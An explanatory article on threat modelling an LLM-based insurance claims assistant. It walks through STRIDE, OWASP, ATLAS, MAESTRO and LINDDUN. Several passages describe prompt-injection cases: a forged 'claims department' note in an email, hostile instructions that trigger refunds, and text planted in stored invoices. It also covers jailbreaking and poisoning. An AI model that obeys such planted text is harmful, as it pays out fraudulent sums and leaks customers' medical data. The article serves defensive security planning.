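# Security threat modelling for enterprise AI deployments: hostile inputs, data residency, access control and acceptance of residual risk

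## What is a threat model for an AI system, and what decision does it serve?

Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it, preferably before the system goes live. Engineers at Microsoft did much of the early work, for ordinary software, from about 1999. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines it as analysing representations of a system to bring out concerns about security and privacy. Nobody can analyse a whole running system, so people analyse a drawing or description of it, and the analysis is only as good as that drawing or description. The written result, called a threat model, is a structured account of the system, what could go wrong with it, what the organisation does about that, and what risk remains.

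A company that lets software read email from strangers can't remove every danger. A threat model helps an executive decide whether to accept the remaining risk, run the system with fewer powers, or not run it. It is much more useful early. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, points out that teams who discover a risk late have fewer choices left and often end up arguing about priorities.

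### The parts of a deployment

The systems discussed here are built around a large language model, which takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by adding one token at a time. The text it works from in a given call is its context, which consists of the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the surrounding software has added. Often the software searches a document store and adds the results to the context, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Memory works in much the same way, except that the stored text comes from the system's earlier sessions.

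Tools are functions outside the model, such as querying a database or sending an email. To use one, the model writes out a request, and ordinary software reads the request and runs the function. An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions this way.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary from run to run, describes an agent as a loop: S → Y → A → O → S′. The state, S, includes the user's goal, the conversation, the retrieved material, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The software puts part of S in the context, and the model produces text, Y, from it. The software parses Y into an action, A, and a tool or outside system returns an observation, O. The software uses O to update the state to S′, and the loop starts again.

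Two places in that loop matter a great deal for security. Ordinary code runs between Y and A, and it can inspect a requested payment and refuse it. O goes back into the context, so anything a tool fetches, including a stranger's email, becomes input to the model.

Most companies rent the model from a provider. Their software sends the context to the provider's servers, which also handle other customers' requests and run filters and routing that the customer never sees. The system also includes the usual logins, databases, network connections and logs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026 guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate co-wrote with five agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that every component widens the attack surface. It advises organisations to handle AI security inside their existing security framework. That seems right, since attackers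 can use a stolen password against an agent just as well as against a payroll system.

### An invented example: the insurer's claims assistant

An invented example is a claims assistant at a medium-sized German insurer. Its users are 200 claims handlers, and customers reach it indirectly by writing to the claims mailbox. The claims files hold names, addresses, bank details and, for injury claims, medical reports. The assistant's four tools let it read the mailbox, search the claims files, save a draft reply for a handler to check and send, and pay a refund of up to €100 without a handler's approval. It keeps no memory between cases. The assistant's own software and the claims database run in the insurer's data centre in Germany. The model runs elsewhere, hosted by a US company that receives the customer's email and extracts from the claims files with every call.

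This is an ordinary deployment, but it already goes beyond official advice. Under the Australian guidance, organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and this one reads medical reports and moves money. In a similar hypothetical scenario from the guidance, an agent sorts customer support tickets, and its owner has given a third-party scheduling component broad access without a proper review. An attacker takes over that component, exploits permissions that the system checked only at start-up, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The guidance isn't binding on a German insurer, but whoever approves the assistant should know that they are departing from it.

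### Three differences from ordinary software

**Instructions and data share one channel in a language model.** A well-built database application keeps the two apart. If the programmer passes a customer's name as a parameter, the database will never run it as a command, whatever the customer types. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent. The model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so the insurer's instructions and the customer's email arrive as one stream. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model treats text as instructions although the text's author has no authority to instruct it.

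Developers can mark off the email with tags or labels. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such marks as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) trains small models on text that puts every instruction and every piece of data in its own labelled block. This steers the model towards separating instructions from data but does not enforce the separation.

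Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that better training can't close the gap completely. In one step of their proof, they imagine an ideal observer who sees only the model's internal representation of some text and must guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each equally likely beforehand. The observer's lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two sources' distributions of representations. TV is 1 if the distributions don't overlap and 0 if they are identical, so any overlap means the observer will sometimes guess wrong.

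The vectors that represent single tokens clearly overlap, since "the" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't measure, overlap in the deeper representations that drive a tool call. Their result is a good reason not to wait for a perfect model, but it doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed. It also doesn't cover systems in which something outside the model decides whether an action may go ahead. For example, the insurer can enforce its €100 limit in ordinary code, which no wording in an email can change.

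**The same input can give different outputs.** The software normally picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Hosted models often give varying outputs even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load. The provider processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add up rounded numbers, which can slightly change the result. When two tokens are nearly tied, that small difference can change which one is picked, and every later token may change too. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test suite varied by double-digit percentages between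 runs at temperature 0.

A few different tokens usually change the wording of a chatbot's reply, but they can change which action an agent takes. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, they turn a customer support agent's order lookup into an escalation to a human.

Testing gets harder as a result. Suppose a hostile email gets an unjustified refund from the assistant once in 200 attempts. A tester who tries it once will almost certainly see the attack fail, but an attacker who sends it 200 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine concludes that security teams can offer only statistical assurances for AI. That's true of the model's behaviour but not of the system as a whole, because the €100 limit holds on every run.

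**The supplier can change the model.** *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that changes to ordinary software components carry version numbers, and that customers test and adopt them deliberately. A model provider, however, can alter the weights, safety policies or serving software without changing the address the customer calls.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers' public documentation and interfaces. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned model names, and five document a name that customers can pin to a fixed snapshot. Only two publish a central list of which snapshot each general name, or alias, currently points to. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. Even when a customer pins a snapshot, the filters and routing around it can change.

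In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 hosted models for changes every hour for over four months. They sent each model a single letter and tested whether the probabilities for the next token had shifted. They found 37 likely changes, across 29 of the models. But 34 of the 37 affected models whose weights anyone can download, and the method works only where the provider reveals token probabilities. It also can't distinguish a retrained model from a new graphics chip. So we don't know how often a closed model like the insurer's changes.

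OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, barring safety or compliance concerns, and as little as two weeks for previews. Its GPT-5 snapshot from 7 August 2025 shuts down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months later. A company that needs a year to get from purchase to production would spend most of those sixteen months preparing to use the model. On Azure, Microsoft lets customers with standard deployments choose to update to each new default version, update when the old version retires, or never update automatically. With the last option, the system stops working when its model version retires.

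### The four questions

Shostack's framework organises most modern threat modelling around four plain questions. He chose the wording carefully, and people keep changing it.

Many teams ask what they are "building" instead of *What are we working on?* Shostack objects that this brings the whole system into the analysis, including finished parts that are expensive to change. The word also fits the insurer poorly, since it is buying the most important part. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's course text on the subject breaks the original question down into users, active components, the data they use, and trust boundaries.

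A trust boundary is a point in the system where data or requests pass between parties trusted to different degrees. The claims mailbox and the connection to the US provider are both trust boundaries. So is the step from the model's output to the refund tool, which is easy to miss because both ends belong to the same assistant. The answer should also list the assets, meaning whatever the organisation would mind losing. These include the medical reports, the refund money, customers' trust and the ability to process claims.

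Shostack keeps the question *What can go wrong?* free of jargon so that executives and engineers can both answer it. Each answer needs a threat source, which is the person, fault or event that could cause the harm. Examples are a fraudster who writes emails, a handler who sends a bad draft without reading it, and a provider that retires a model.

ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, describes threat modelling as looking at the enterprise with the mindset of a hacker. That is useful for finding fraudsters, but it can miss problems that no attacker causes. The Threat Modeling Manifesto warns against exaggerated attention to adversaries, which is better advice for AI agents because so much can go wrong when nobody is attacking.

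*What are we going to do about it?* A team can reduce a risk, eliminate it, transfer it or accept it. For the refund tool, the insurer could cap the payments, remove the tool, buy cover against the losses, or accept them. Inherent risk is the risk before the organisation applies its controls, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. Without controls, a customer who steered the assistant could make it pay out any sum. With the €100 limit and, say, a ceiling of 50 refunds a day, the insurer could lose at most €5,000 a day. The €100 limit could be counted as a control or as part of the design, so a threat model should state which controls its inherent risk figure excludes.

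For the question *Did we do a good job?*, the Manifesto asks whether the job was "good enough", which is kinder to beginners. Shostack worries that "good enough" draws attention away from whether the work improves over the years. A more immediate difficulty with a rented model is that the answer can change from yes to no within a month, even if nobody at the insurer has changed anything.

### Who takes part, and when

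The system owner runs the assistant day to day and knows what it is for. At the insurer, that might be the manager of the claims IT team. The risk owner is accountable for a risk and entitled to accept it, and is plausibly the head of claims, whose department would bear the losses. The chief information security officer (CISO) runs the company's information security. ISACA gives the CISO ultimate responsibility for threat modelling, and senior executives the job of setting how much risk the company will tolerate. The Manifesto calls for everyone to be involved and warns against relying on one expert. The two positions are largely compatible, because the CISO makes sure the work happens, while a claims handler is far more likely to know which customer emails already look like fraud.

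The data protection officer advises on personal data and monitors compliance. EU law requires many organisations to have one and bars the officer from other duties that would create a conflict of interest, so the insurer shouldn't ask its officer to approve the assistant as a business decision. The provider rarely attends the discussions, so the insurer has to rely on the provider's contract and documentation, and mark as unknown whatever they leave out.

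Teams usually seek approval at purchase, pilot and production. ISACA recommends risk checks before a company takes on a vendor. This timing matters because the insurer can negotiate where the provider processes data, how much notice it gives of model changes, and which logs it hands over before signing the contract, but mostly has to accept the agreed terms afterwards.

A pilot limits the damage while people learn how the system behaves. The Australian guidance recommends phased deployment, in which access and autonomy grow step by step and shrink again after failures. The insurer might start with ten handlers and the refund tool switched off. These limits don't protect confidentiality, because a pilot on real claims sends real medical reports to the US provider from the first day. The insurer therefore has to settle the data questions before the pilot.

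By the time of the production decision, the team should have pilot measurements to compare with the guesses in the threat model. If the refund tool was off throughout the pilot, the team will have learned little about refunds, and approving the full assistant on that evidence would be a mistake. The insurer could run a second pilot with the tool on, go live without it, or refuse approval. David C tells security teams and risk owners to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product will remove, and adds that a language model may be the wrong choice if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

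## How is the system mapped and its threats listed?

Microsoft's engineers arrived at four steps for threat modelling: diagramming, threat enumeration, mitigation and verification (Shostack, 2008, *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft*). Mistakes in the first two steps are serious because a team won't protect a component that its diagram leaves out.

Before drawing anything, the team writes down what the system does. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* suggests covering the business functions, the roles of the people and systems involved, the kinds of data, the number of users and any special legal requirements. For the claims assistant, a page of plain prose would be enough, as long as it mentions the medical reports.

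### The data flow diagram

A data flow diagram shows a system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties and the data flows between them. In *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues draw a process as a circle, a store as two parallel lines, an outside party as a rectangle and a flow as a one-way arrow. A dotted line marks each trust boundary.

Hernan and colleagues use the example of a system that collects accounting files from a sales force and produces weekly reports. In their first drawing, data enters the analysis database and never comes out, because the customer hadn't mentioned who would read it. They count this as an error, since every store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads it. The insurer could easily make the same mistake with the assistant's logs. If it can't name the person who reads them, a run of odd refunds will go unnoticed.

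Data also can't move from a person to a disk without passing through a program. A customer's email reaches the claims mailbox through a mail server, and that server belongs in the drawing because it is where the insurer can check whether the sender's address is genuine.

A team can keep the drawing readable by merging elements that use the same technology and are inside the same trust boundary. The assistant's three tools for reading and saving text could share a circle. The refund tool should have its own, because it moves money.

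The insurer's diagram has three outside parties: the people who write to the mailbox, the claims handlers and the US provider. Its processes are the mail server, the assistant's own software, the text tools and the refund tool. Its stores are the mailbox, the claims database, the drafts folder, the payment records and the logs.

The assistant has trust boundaries at the mailbox, the provider connection and the refund tool. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds another where software assembles the context, because assumptions about trust build up there unnoticed. At that point, the insurer's instructions, a stranger's email and extracts from the claims files become one text.

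The flow from the claims database to the assistant's software needs as careful a check as the exposed flows, even though it stays inside the German data centre. The claims files are full of letters, repair invoices and medical reports that outsiders wrote, so their contents deserve no more trust than the email does, wherever the insurer stores them. This is stricter than the general advice from Hernan and colleagues, who suggest checking flows between two trusted ends, but with less effort than exposed ones. They describe a disagreement in which a strict theorist would ignore such flows and a practitioner would reply that anything can fail.

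### Assets and threat sources

Teams tend to list only databases and passwords as assets. Microsoft adds users' trust in the output, the integrity of instructions and context, and the integrity of the agent's actions. For the insurer, one such asset is the accuracy of what it tells customers about their cover, which could be expensive to lose even though a thief would not want it.

Microsoft also recommends asking what the system should never do. The insurer might decide that the assistant must never pay into a bank account that isn't already on the claims file, and never send an email itself. The drafting tool already prevents the assistant from sending emails, but nothing in the refund tool's description guarantees that payments go only to accounts on file. The team should find out whether the tool enforces this before going further.

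Next to each asset, the team lists who or what could damage it. For customers' medical reports, these include a data thief, a curious handler, an estranged spouse who knows the policy number, and a search function that mixes up the records of two people with the same name.

### STRIDE, category by category

Once the drawing is finished, the team searches it for threats. According to Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007), the company used to ask engineers to brainstorm at this point, and found that they did much better with some structure. STRIDE, a set of six threat categories, provides that structure. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), an article from the security testing firm Bishop Fox.

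Spoofing is pretending to be someone or something else. Anyone can write to the claims mailbox under a customer's name, so the assistant faces ordinary spoofing. Using a language model also allows a kind of spoofing that checking the sender won't catch. A fraudster can write from their own address and include a paragraph headed "Note from the claims department", which the model may treat as a real internal note.

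Tampering is changing data or code without authorization, as when an intruder edits the bank details in a claims file. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), one of two frameworks with that name, extends the category to include contaminating a model's training data. Prompt injection fits this category poorly, because an email containing hostile instructions arrives exactly as its author wrote it.

Repudiation is denying an action, honestly or falsely, when nobody can prove otherwise. Teaching slides from Rose-Hulman, a US engineering college, draw on Shostack's 2014 book and give the designer's question as "what evidence do you have?" Suppose the payment log shows only that the assistant's account paid €80. The insurer can't tell whether a handler's request, a customer's email or a chance slip by the model caused the payment. Rerunning the case may not show which, because the model can answer differently the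 second time, so the insurer has to store the exact context and output. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, an attacker approves payments under a procurement agent's own identity, and the normal-looking logs delay discovery.

Information disclosure is giving information to someone who has no right to see it. Hernan and colleagues note that an attacker who can read a running program's memory may not need to break into the database. The assistant's context offers a similar shortcut, because it holds extracts from claims files next to a stranger's email, and the model can copy those extracts into its reply to the stranger.

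Denial of service means using up the resources a system needs to work. With a rented model, the attacker can also run up the bill. The Australian guidance describes "sponge" attacks, which use inputs designed to consume as much computing power or as many calls as possible.

Elevation of privilege means doing something without permission. In ordinary software, the attacker typically gains an administrator's rights. For AI systems, *STRIDE-AI* matches it with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its rules. A customer who talks the assistant into issuing a refund gains a privilege without logging in, because the assistant acts with its own permissions.

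The categories attach to the diagram through a chart, so that the team checks only the combinations that make sense:

| Diagram element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | yes | | yes | | | |
| Process | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Data store | | yes | (see below) | yes | yes | |
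| Data flow | | yes | | yes | yes | |

Hernan and colleagues leave repudiation blank for data stores. Shostack's later version has a question mark there, which is sensible because someone who can edit a log can erase the evidence of what they did.

The list gets long quickly. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies a real system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The system has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. By the chart, that makes 60 + 21 + 81 + 4 = 166 combinations to check. The paper limits its analysis to the four processes that use generative AI and the flows in and out of them, which leaves fewer than 60 combinations.

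Many combinations of element and threat type pose no real threat. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* lists at least 18 threats for one tiny diagram and dismisses most as not meaningful. For instance, if a component treats all its callers alike, it doesn't matter that one caller could pose as another.

### Where language models strain STRIDE

The shape that a team chooses for the model determines which threats it checks. It is safer to draw the provider as a rectangle and the model as a circle inside its own trust boundary. The chart lists all six threats for a circle, including the possibility that a stranger's text could steer the model into using a tool. If the team drew the model as a rectangle because the insurer can't see inside the provider's systems, it would check only whether someone could impersonate the provider and whether the provider could deny having received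 a request. The other four threats would go unchecked for the least predictable part of the system.

Bishop Fox describes an agent as a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. It may be a trusted insider to one component and a possible attacker to another.

Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into one category either. A team could classify it as spoofing, tampering or elevation of privilege, but the choice matters less than recording the threat. Hernan and colleagues meet a similar case in their sales system, where deleting a name from a list could count as tampering or as denial of service, and they tell readers not to get hung up on terminology.

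Failures without an attacker are a bigger problem. If the model confidently misstates a customer's cover and a busy handler sends the message, the insurer has misinformed its customer, but nobody has spoofed, tampered with or stolen anything. A check against all six categories can therefore miss the failure.

Checking each component separately, as STRIDE does, also doesn't show that the whole system is safe, a weakness that long predates agents. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that threats often appear only when someone joins systems together. An agent makes the problem worse because it decides at run time which tools to combine.

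### What the additions supply

The older of the two frameworks called STRIDE-AI helps with failures that can happen without an attacker. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) sorts the assets of a machine-learning system into data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. It then applies failure mode and effects analysis, a method from the military and aerospace industries. The team writes down what each asset is for and what it depends on, identifies defects that could stop it from working, and records the causes and effects of each defect. A security analyst then matches these failure modes to STRIDE threats.

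The function of the claims-file extracts in the assistant's context is to supply the facts of one customer's claim, which depends on the search tool finding the right file. One failure mode is that the tool returns the file of another customer with the same name. The effect is that a draft reply quotes a stranger's medical report, which is information disclosure under STRIDE. A team looking only for intruders might miss this failure. Mauri and Damiani were thinking of trained models, and much of their framework concerns training data that the insurer neither owns nor sees, but their questions work just as well for an insurer that rents its model.

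MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue run by the US research organisation MITRE, describes how an attacker could carry out a threat such as elevation of privilege. It lists tactics (what an attacker is trying to achieve), techniques (how they do it), mitigations and case studies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a phase of MITRE's joint work with companies, which ended with the April 2026 updates, added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and extended coverage of agents and language models.

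Each technique has a maturity label that shows how strong the evidence for it is. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means that someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. A team can use the labels to avoid giving an attack shown only in a laboratory the same attention as one that criminals already use. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, so a threat model should state which version the team consulted.

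The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes much shorter lists. OWASP (2026) released the current *Top 10 for LLM Applications* on 3 August. SC Media gives the ten risks in order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data or model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and careless handling of the model's output.

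Excessive agency means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Hidden context exposure means leaking standing instructions and tool descriptions that users aren't meant to see. OWASP advises assuming that people will find them and keeping passwords out of them. Vector and embedding weaknesses concern the search index behind retrieval-augmented generation. Misinformation includes the confident but wrong statement about insurance cover, which STRIDE doesn't identify.

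OWASP's top ten is a good checklist but a poor guide to how likely each threat is. Cyber Security News reports that practitioners' votes got about 75% of the weight and incident data about 25%. The data came from 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection wouldn't make the top ten on raw incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams fight it so hard that few clean cases reach public databases. That may be true, but the same data would also fit a threat that experts overrate.

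OWASP's separate list for agents dates from December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, give a real incident for most of its entries:

- agent goal hijack, in which hostile content changes what the agent is trying to do
- tool misuse
- identity and privilege abuse
- agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning
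- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

The ninth entry, about trust, matters for an assistant whose main safeguard is a handler who reads the drafts, because a fluent explanation can persuade people to approve something harmful.

MAESTRO organises threats by the layer of the system in which they arise. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where users and other agents interact with the system. The security and compliance layer spans the other six. A team maps its system onto the layers, checks each layer against a list of threats, looks for attacks that cross between layers, assesses the risks,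 plans mitigations, and then implements and monitors them.

In Huang's example of a cross-layer attack, an intruder breaks into the infrastructure and plants false data in the agent's store, which poisons the next update of the model. For the insurer, the attack would stop at the data store unless the provider trains on customers' data, a useful question for the contract negotiations. The evaluation layer is also easy to forget, but its monitoring tools often store copies of whatever passes through an agent, so the assistant's logs could become a second, less protected collection of medical reports.

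None of these catalogues deals properly with privacy, where harm can come from a system that works as its owner intended. LINDDUN covers privacy with seven categories, which Huang lists as linkability, identifiability, non-repudiation, detectability, disclosure of information, unawareness and non-compliance. Unawareness applies to the assistant because customers may not know that emails go to the US provider. That flow is authorised, so it isn't a threat under STRIDE. Detectability means that an outsider can learn that a record exists without reading it, for example from a draft that declines to discuss "your earlier injury claim".

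STRIDE lists repudiation as a threat, but LINDDUN lists non-repudiation as one, because a person may have good reason not to want permanent proof of what they said or did. Storing every context in full would help the insurer explain its refunds, but it would also keep every customer's medical details in the logs. The team has to use its own judgment to decide how much to keep and for how long.

### Starting from assets, attacks or business impact

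These methods also start from different points. Microsoft advises teams to "Start with assets, not attacks", and Mauri and Damiani do the same. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe an attack-centred alternative, ADMIn, in which the team works through a set list of attacks on datasets, models and inputs. PASTA, a seven-stage method, starts with business objectives and ends with risk and impact analysis.

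Starting from a list of assets can uncover attacks that nobody has seen before. If the insurer wants to protect bank details, it can examine every route to them, including routes that no catalogue mentions. It will still overlook threats to assets it forgot to list, and abstract assets such as accuracy are the easiest to forget.

Starting from a catalogue of known attacks suits a team that is new to language models, since few claims managers would think that an attacker might hide instructions in a repair invoice. But the team may then miss attacks that the catalogue leaves out.

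Executives understand business impact best, and considering it also brings in dull but expensive events, such as a fortnight's backlog after the provider retires a model. But Huang considers PASTA more complex and resource-intensive than some of its rivals, and a medium-sized insurer is unlikely to work through its seven stages for one assistant. It would do better to start with assets, use the attack catalogues to find what it missed, and ask the head of claims which outcomes would do the most harm.

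### Does AI need a framework of its own?

Huang argues that the older methods leave serious gaps. STRIDE, in Huang's view, is a reasonable starting point but doesn't adequately cover unpredictable agents, goals that drift from their intended purpose, attacks on machine learning, or collusion between agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) offers some support from practice. The company's red team, which attacks Microsoft's own AI systems to find weaknesses, wrote its first list of agent failures in 2025 because the threats it was seeing didn't fit existing frameworks.

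The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, however, advise organisations to keep AI security inside existing frameworks, by which they mean access management, monitoring and incident response as a whole rather than STRIDE in particular. They tell organisations to use OWASP's and MITRE's catalogues within those frameworks, but admit that the catalogues may miss attacks unique to agents and that analysing one component at a time isn't enough.

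The agencies recommend STPA-Sec, a method from safety engineering, for that. Analysts begin with the losses they can't accept and ask which actions would lead to them if taken at the wrong time or not taken at all. Applying this to the assistant might reveal that it can refund a customer whom a handler paid manually an hour earlier, even with every component working correctly.

Bishop Fox combines STRIDE and MAESTRO, and models three versions of a travel-booking agent to show when each is useful. The simplest version only looks things up in an internal database. Replacing the agent with ordinary software would barely change the threats, so STRIDE is enough. Once the agent can call outside airlines' systems and approval workflows, the firm goes through MAESTRO's layers. For a full company deployment, it uses both, and it notes that some organisations treat their own agents as insider threats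 from the start.

The example also shows the limits of the layers. Bishop Fox lists an agent with excessive permissions under the security layer in one place and under infrastructure in another, and notes that the second case is also tampering in STRIDE. So the layers helped the analysts look in more places, but a STRIDE team with a good diagram could have found the same flaw.

Some of the gaps Huang lists can be closed in the same way. Poisoning training data, for example, is tampering with an asset that older diagrams didn't include. Goals that drift without an attacker are a real gap, as are mistakes people make because they trust an agent too much. Huang argues from what the categories cover and doesn't compare the methods on the same system, so the post doesn't show how many threats a team would miss.

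Combining the methods can take little work. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break* (2026) builds on an earlier analysis of a healthcare assistant. That analysis applied STRIDE to every element, then added entries from ATLAS, OWASP's list and conventional infrastructure threats. The threats fell into three families: ordinary cyberattacks, attacks on the model, and manipulation through conversation. The analysts then assigned them to eight security boundaries in a single diagram.

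The insurer has one agent and a security process that already works, so it has little reason to replace the process. It could keep STRIDE as the base, check the result against ATLAS and both OWASP lists, and use LINDDUN because of the medical data. It is worth spending an hour at the end on MAESTRO's layers to check whether the team has missed a whole part of the system.

### The assistant's threats

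A catalogue entry such as "prompt injection" is too vague to list as it stands. Whoever later judges how bad each threat is and who should deal with it will need to know where it happens, who or what causes it, and what the insurer loses. Prompt injection appears twice below because the two cases differ in all three respects.

| | What goes wrong | Element | Source | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Instructions in an email make the assistant pay an unjustified refund | Refund tool | Fraudster | Up to €100 each time, or €5,000 a day with a ceiling of 50 refunds |
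| T2 | The assistant accepts a forged sender address and drafts a reply containing claim details | Mail server | Estranged spouse or data thief | Medical or bank details reach the wrong person |
| T3 | The search returns the file of another customer with the same name | Claims search tool | Faulty matching | A stranger's medical report appears in a reply |
| T4 | Instructions in a stored invoice make the model favour a higher settlement | Claims database | Dishonest repair firm | Inflated payments that handlers believe they chose themselves |
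| T5 | A handler sends a confident, wrong statement about cover | Drafts folder | Model error and a hurried handler | Complaints, legal disputes and loss of trust |
| T6 | A flood of long emails uses up the model quota | Assistant's software | Vandal, or another firm's automatic replies | High bills and a backlog of claims |
| T7 | The log can't show who or what caused a refund | Logs | Dishonest handler who exploits the gap | Undetected fraud and lost disputes |
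| T8 | An intruder reads requests held by the provider | Flow to the provider | Criminal or rogue employee at the provider | Exposure of many customers' medical reports |
| T9 | The provider changes or retires the model | Hosted model | Provider's business decision | Worse drafts that nobody notices, or a stoppage |

T3, T5 and T9 need no attacker. A team that had searched only for hackers would have left out a third of the list.

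The team should also record each threat it ruled out and why, so that a reviewer can disagree. For example, insecure communication between agents doesn't apply, because there is only one agent. Memory poisoning should stay on the list even though the assistant keeps no memory between cases, because the claims files can have much the same effect. A repair firm can plant a sentence in an invoice, and the assistant may first read it months later, when a handler reopens the claim.

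## How well do these methods find the threats that matter?

The insurer's list has nine threats, but we can't tell from it how many are missing. The most detailed measurements of what teams miss come from studies of ordinary software, mostly with students as participants. There is less research on AI systems, and much of it checks a method's output against a catalogue of threats.

### What students missed with STRIDE

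*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015) reports what Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen describe as the first measurements of the effort STRIDE takes and the results it produces. In the main part of the study, 41 final-year master's students in ten teams analysed an online publishing system for newspapers. They had about 50 pages of documentation, a catalogue of possible threats and more training than most Microsoft practitioners got.

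Two of the researchers marked the reports independently and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats. They calculated two scores:

- Precision = correct threats reported ÷ all threats reported
- Recall = correct threats reported ÷ all threats that a team should have reported

Precision averaged 0.81, which is decent, but recall averaged only 0.36. The typical team reported 21 correct threats and 5 wrong ones, and missed 39. Each correct threat took about 33 minutes to find, and writing it up roughly doubled the time.

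Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours didn't find more threats. The students mostly rated the work as easy or normal. Teams that rated finding threats as harder tended to find more of them, so finding the exercise easy is probably a warning sign.

In the third year, 16 more students analysed a version of the system with login and permission controls. Their diagrams were over three times as large, and recall was 0.31. With only four teams, this is weak evidence that recall declined, but decent evidence that the first result wasn't due to chance.

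The researchers counted a threat as missed whenever a team gave no example of an applicable catalogue entry, so a trivial entry weighed as much as a disastrous one. The students covered about a third of the applicable entries, but that doesn't show how much of the danger they missed. Professionals who know the business might do better, although these students had the catalogue in front of them.

Given the spread, the insurer could have two groups list threats separately before comparing notes. Suppose one group lists 12 threats, the other lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first group found 60% of the second group's threats. If it also found 60% of all threats, its 12 would imply a total of about 20, but the two lists together contain only 16. The true total is probably higher than 20, because both groups will tend to notice the same obvious threats.

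Counting threats also doesn't show which ones are serious. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) used two industrial case studies to compare a technique that considers risk first with one that considers it last. Productivity was about the same, but the risk-first participants found twice as many high-priority threats, while the others found more medium and low ones. That is a good reason to ask the head of claims at the start of the exercise, and not only at the end, which outcomes would do the most harm.

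The evidence on data flow diagrams is less favourable to a method that starts by drawing one. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students a list of real and invented threats. When students had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, adding a data flow diagram made no significant difference to how well they told the real threats from the invented ones. The students still thought the data flow diagrams were useful.

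Participants in this experiment checked a finished list, so the results don't show whether drawing the diagram helps a team find threats, which is the main reason to draw one. But whoever reviews the insurer's threat model should get the written description as well as the diagram.

### Three AI methods on one email system

The market-report system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied is fairly similar to the claims assistant, because it also reads customer emails, in this case with PDF attachments.

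In June 2025, the researchers first searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for methods suited to such a system and found 337 papers. They kept papers in English, from established venues, that described a method based on a system's architecture and covered threats relevant to generative AI. After they read titles and abstracts, 137 papers remained, and after they read the full texts, 8 did. Four of the eight targeted older kinds of machine learning, and most had no evidence stronger than a case study.

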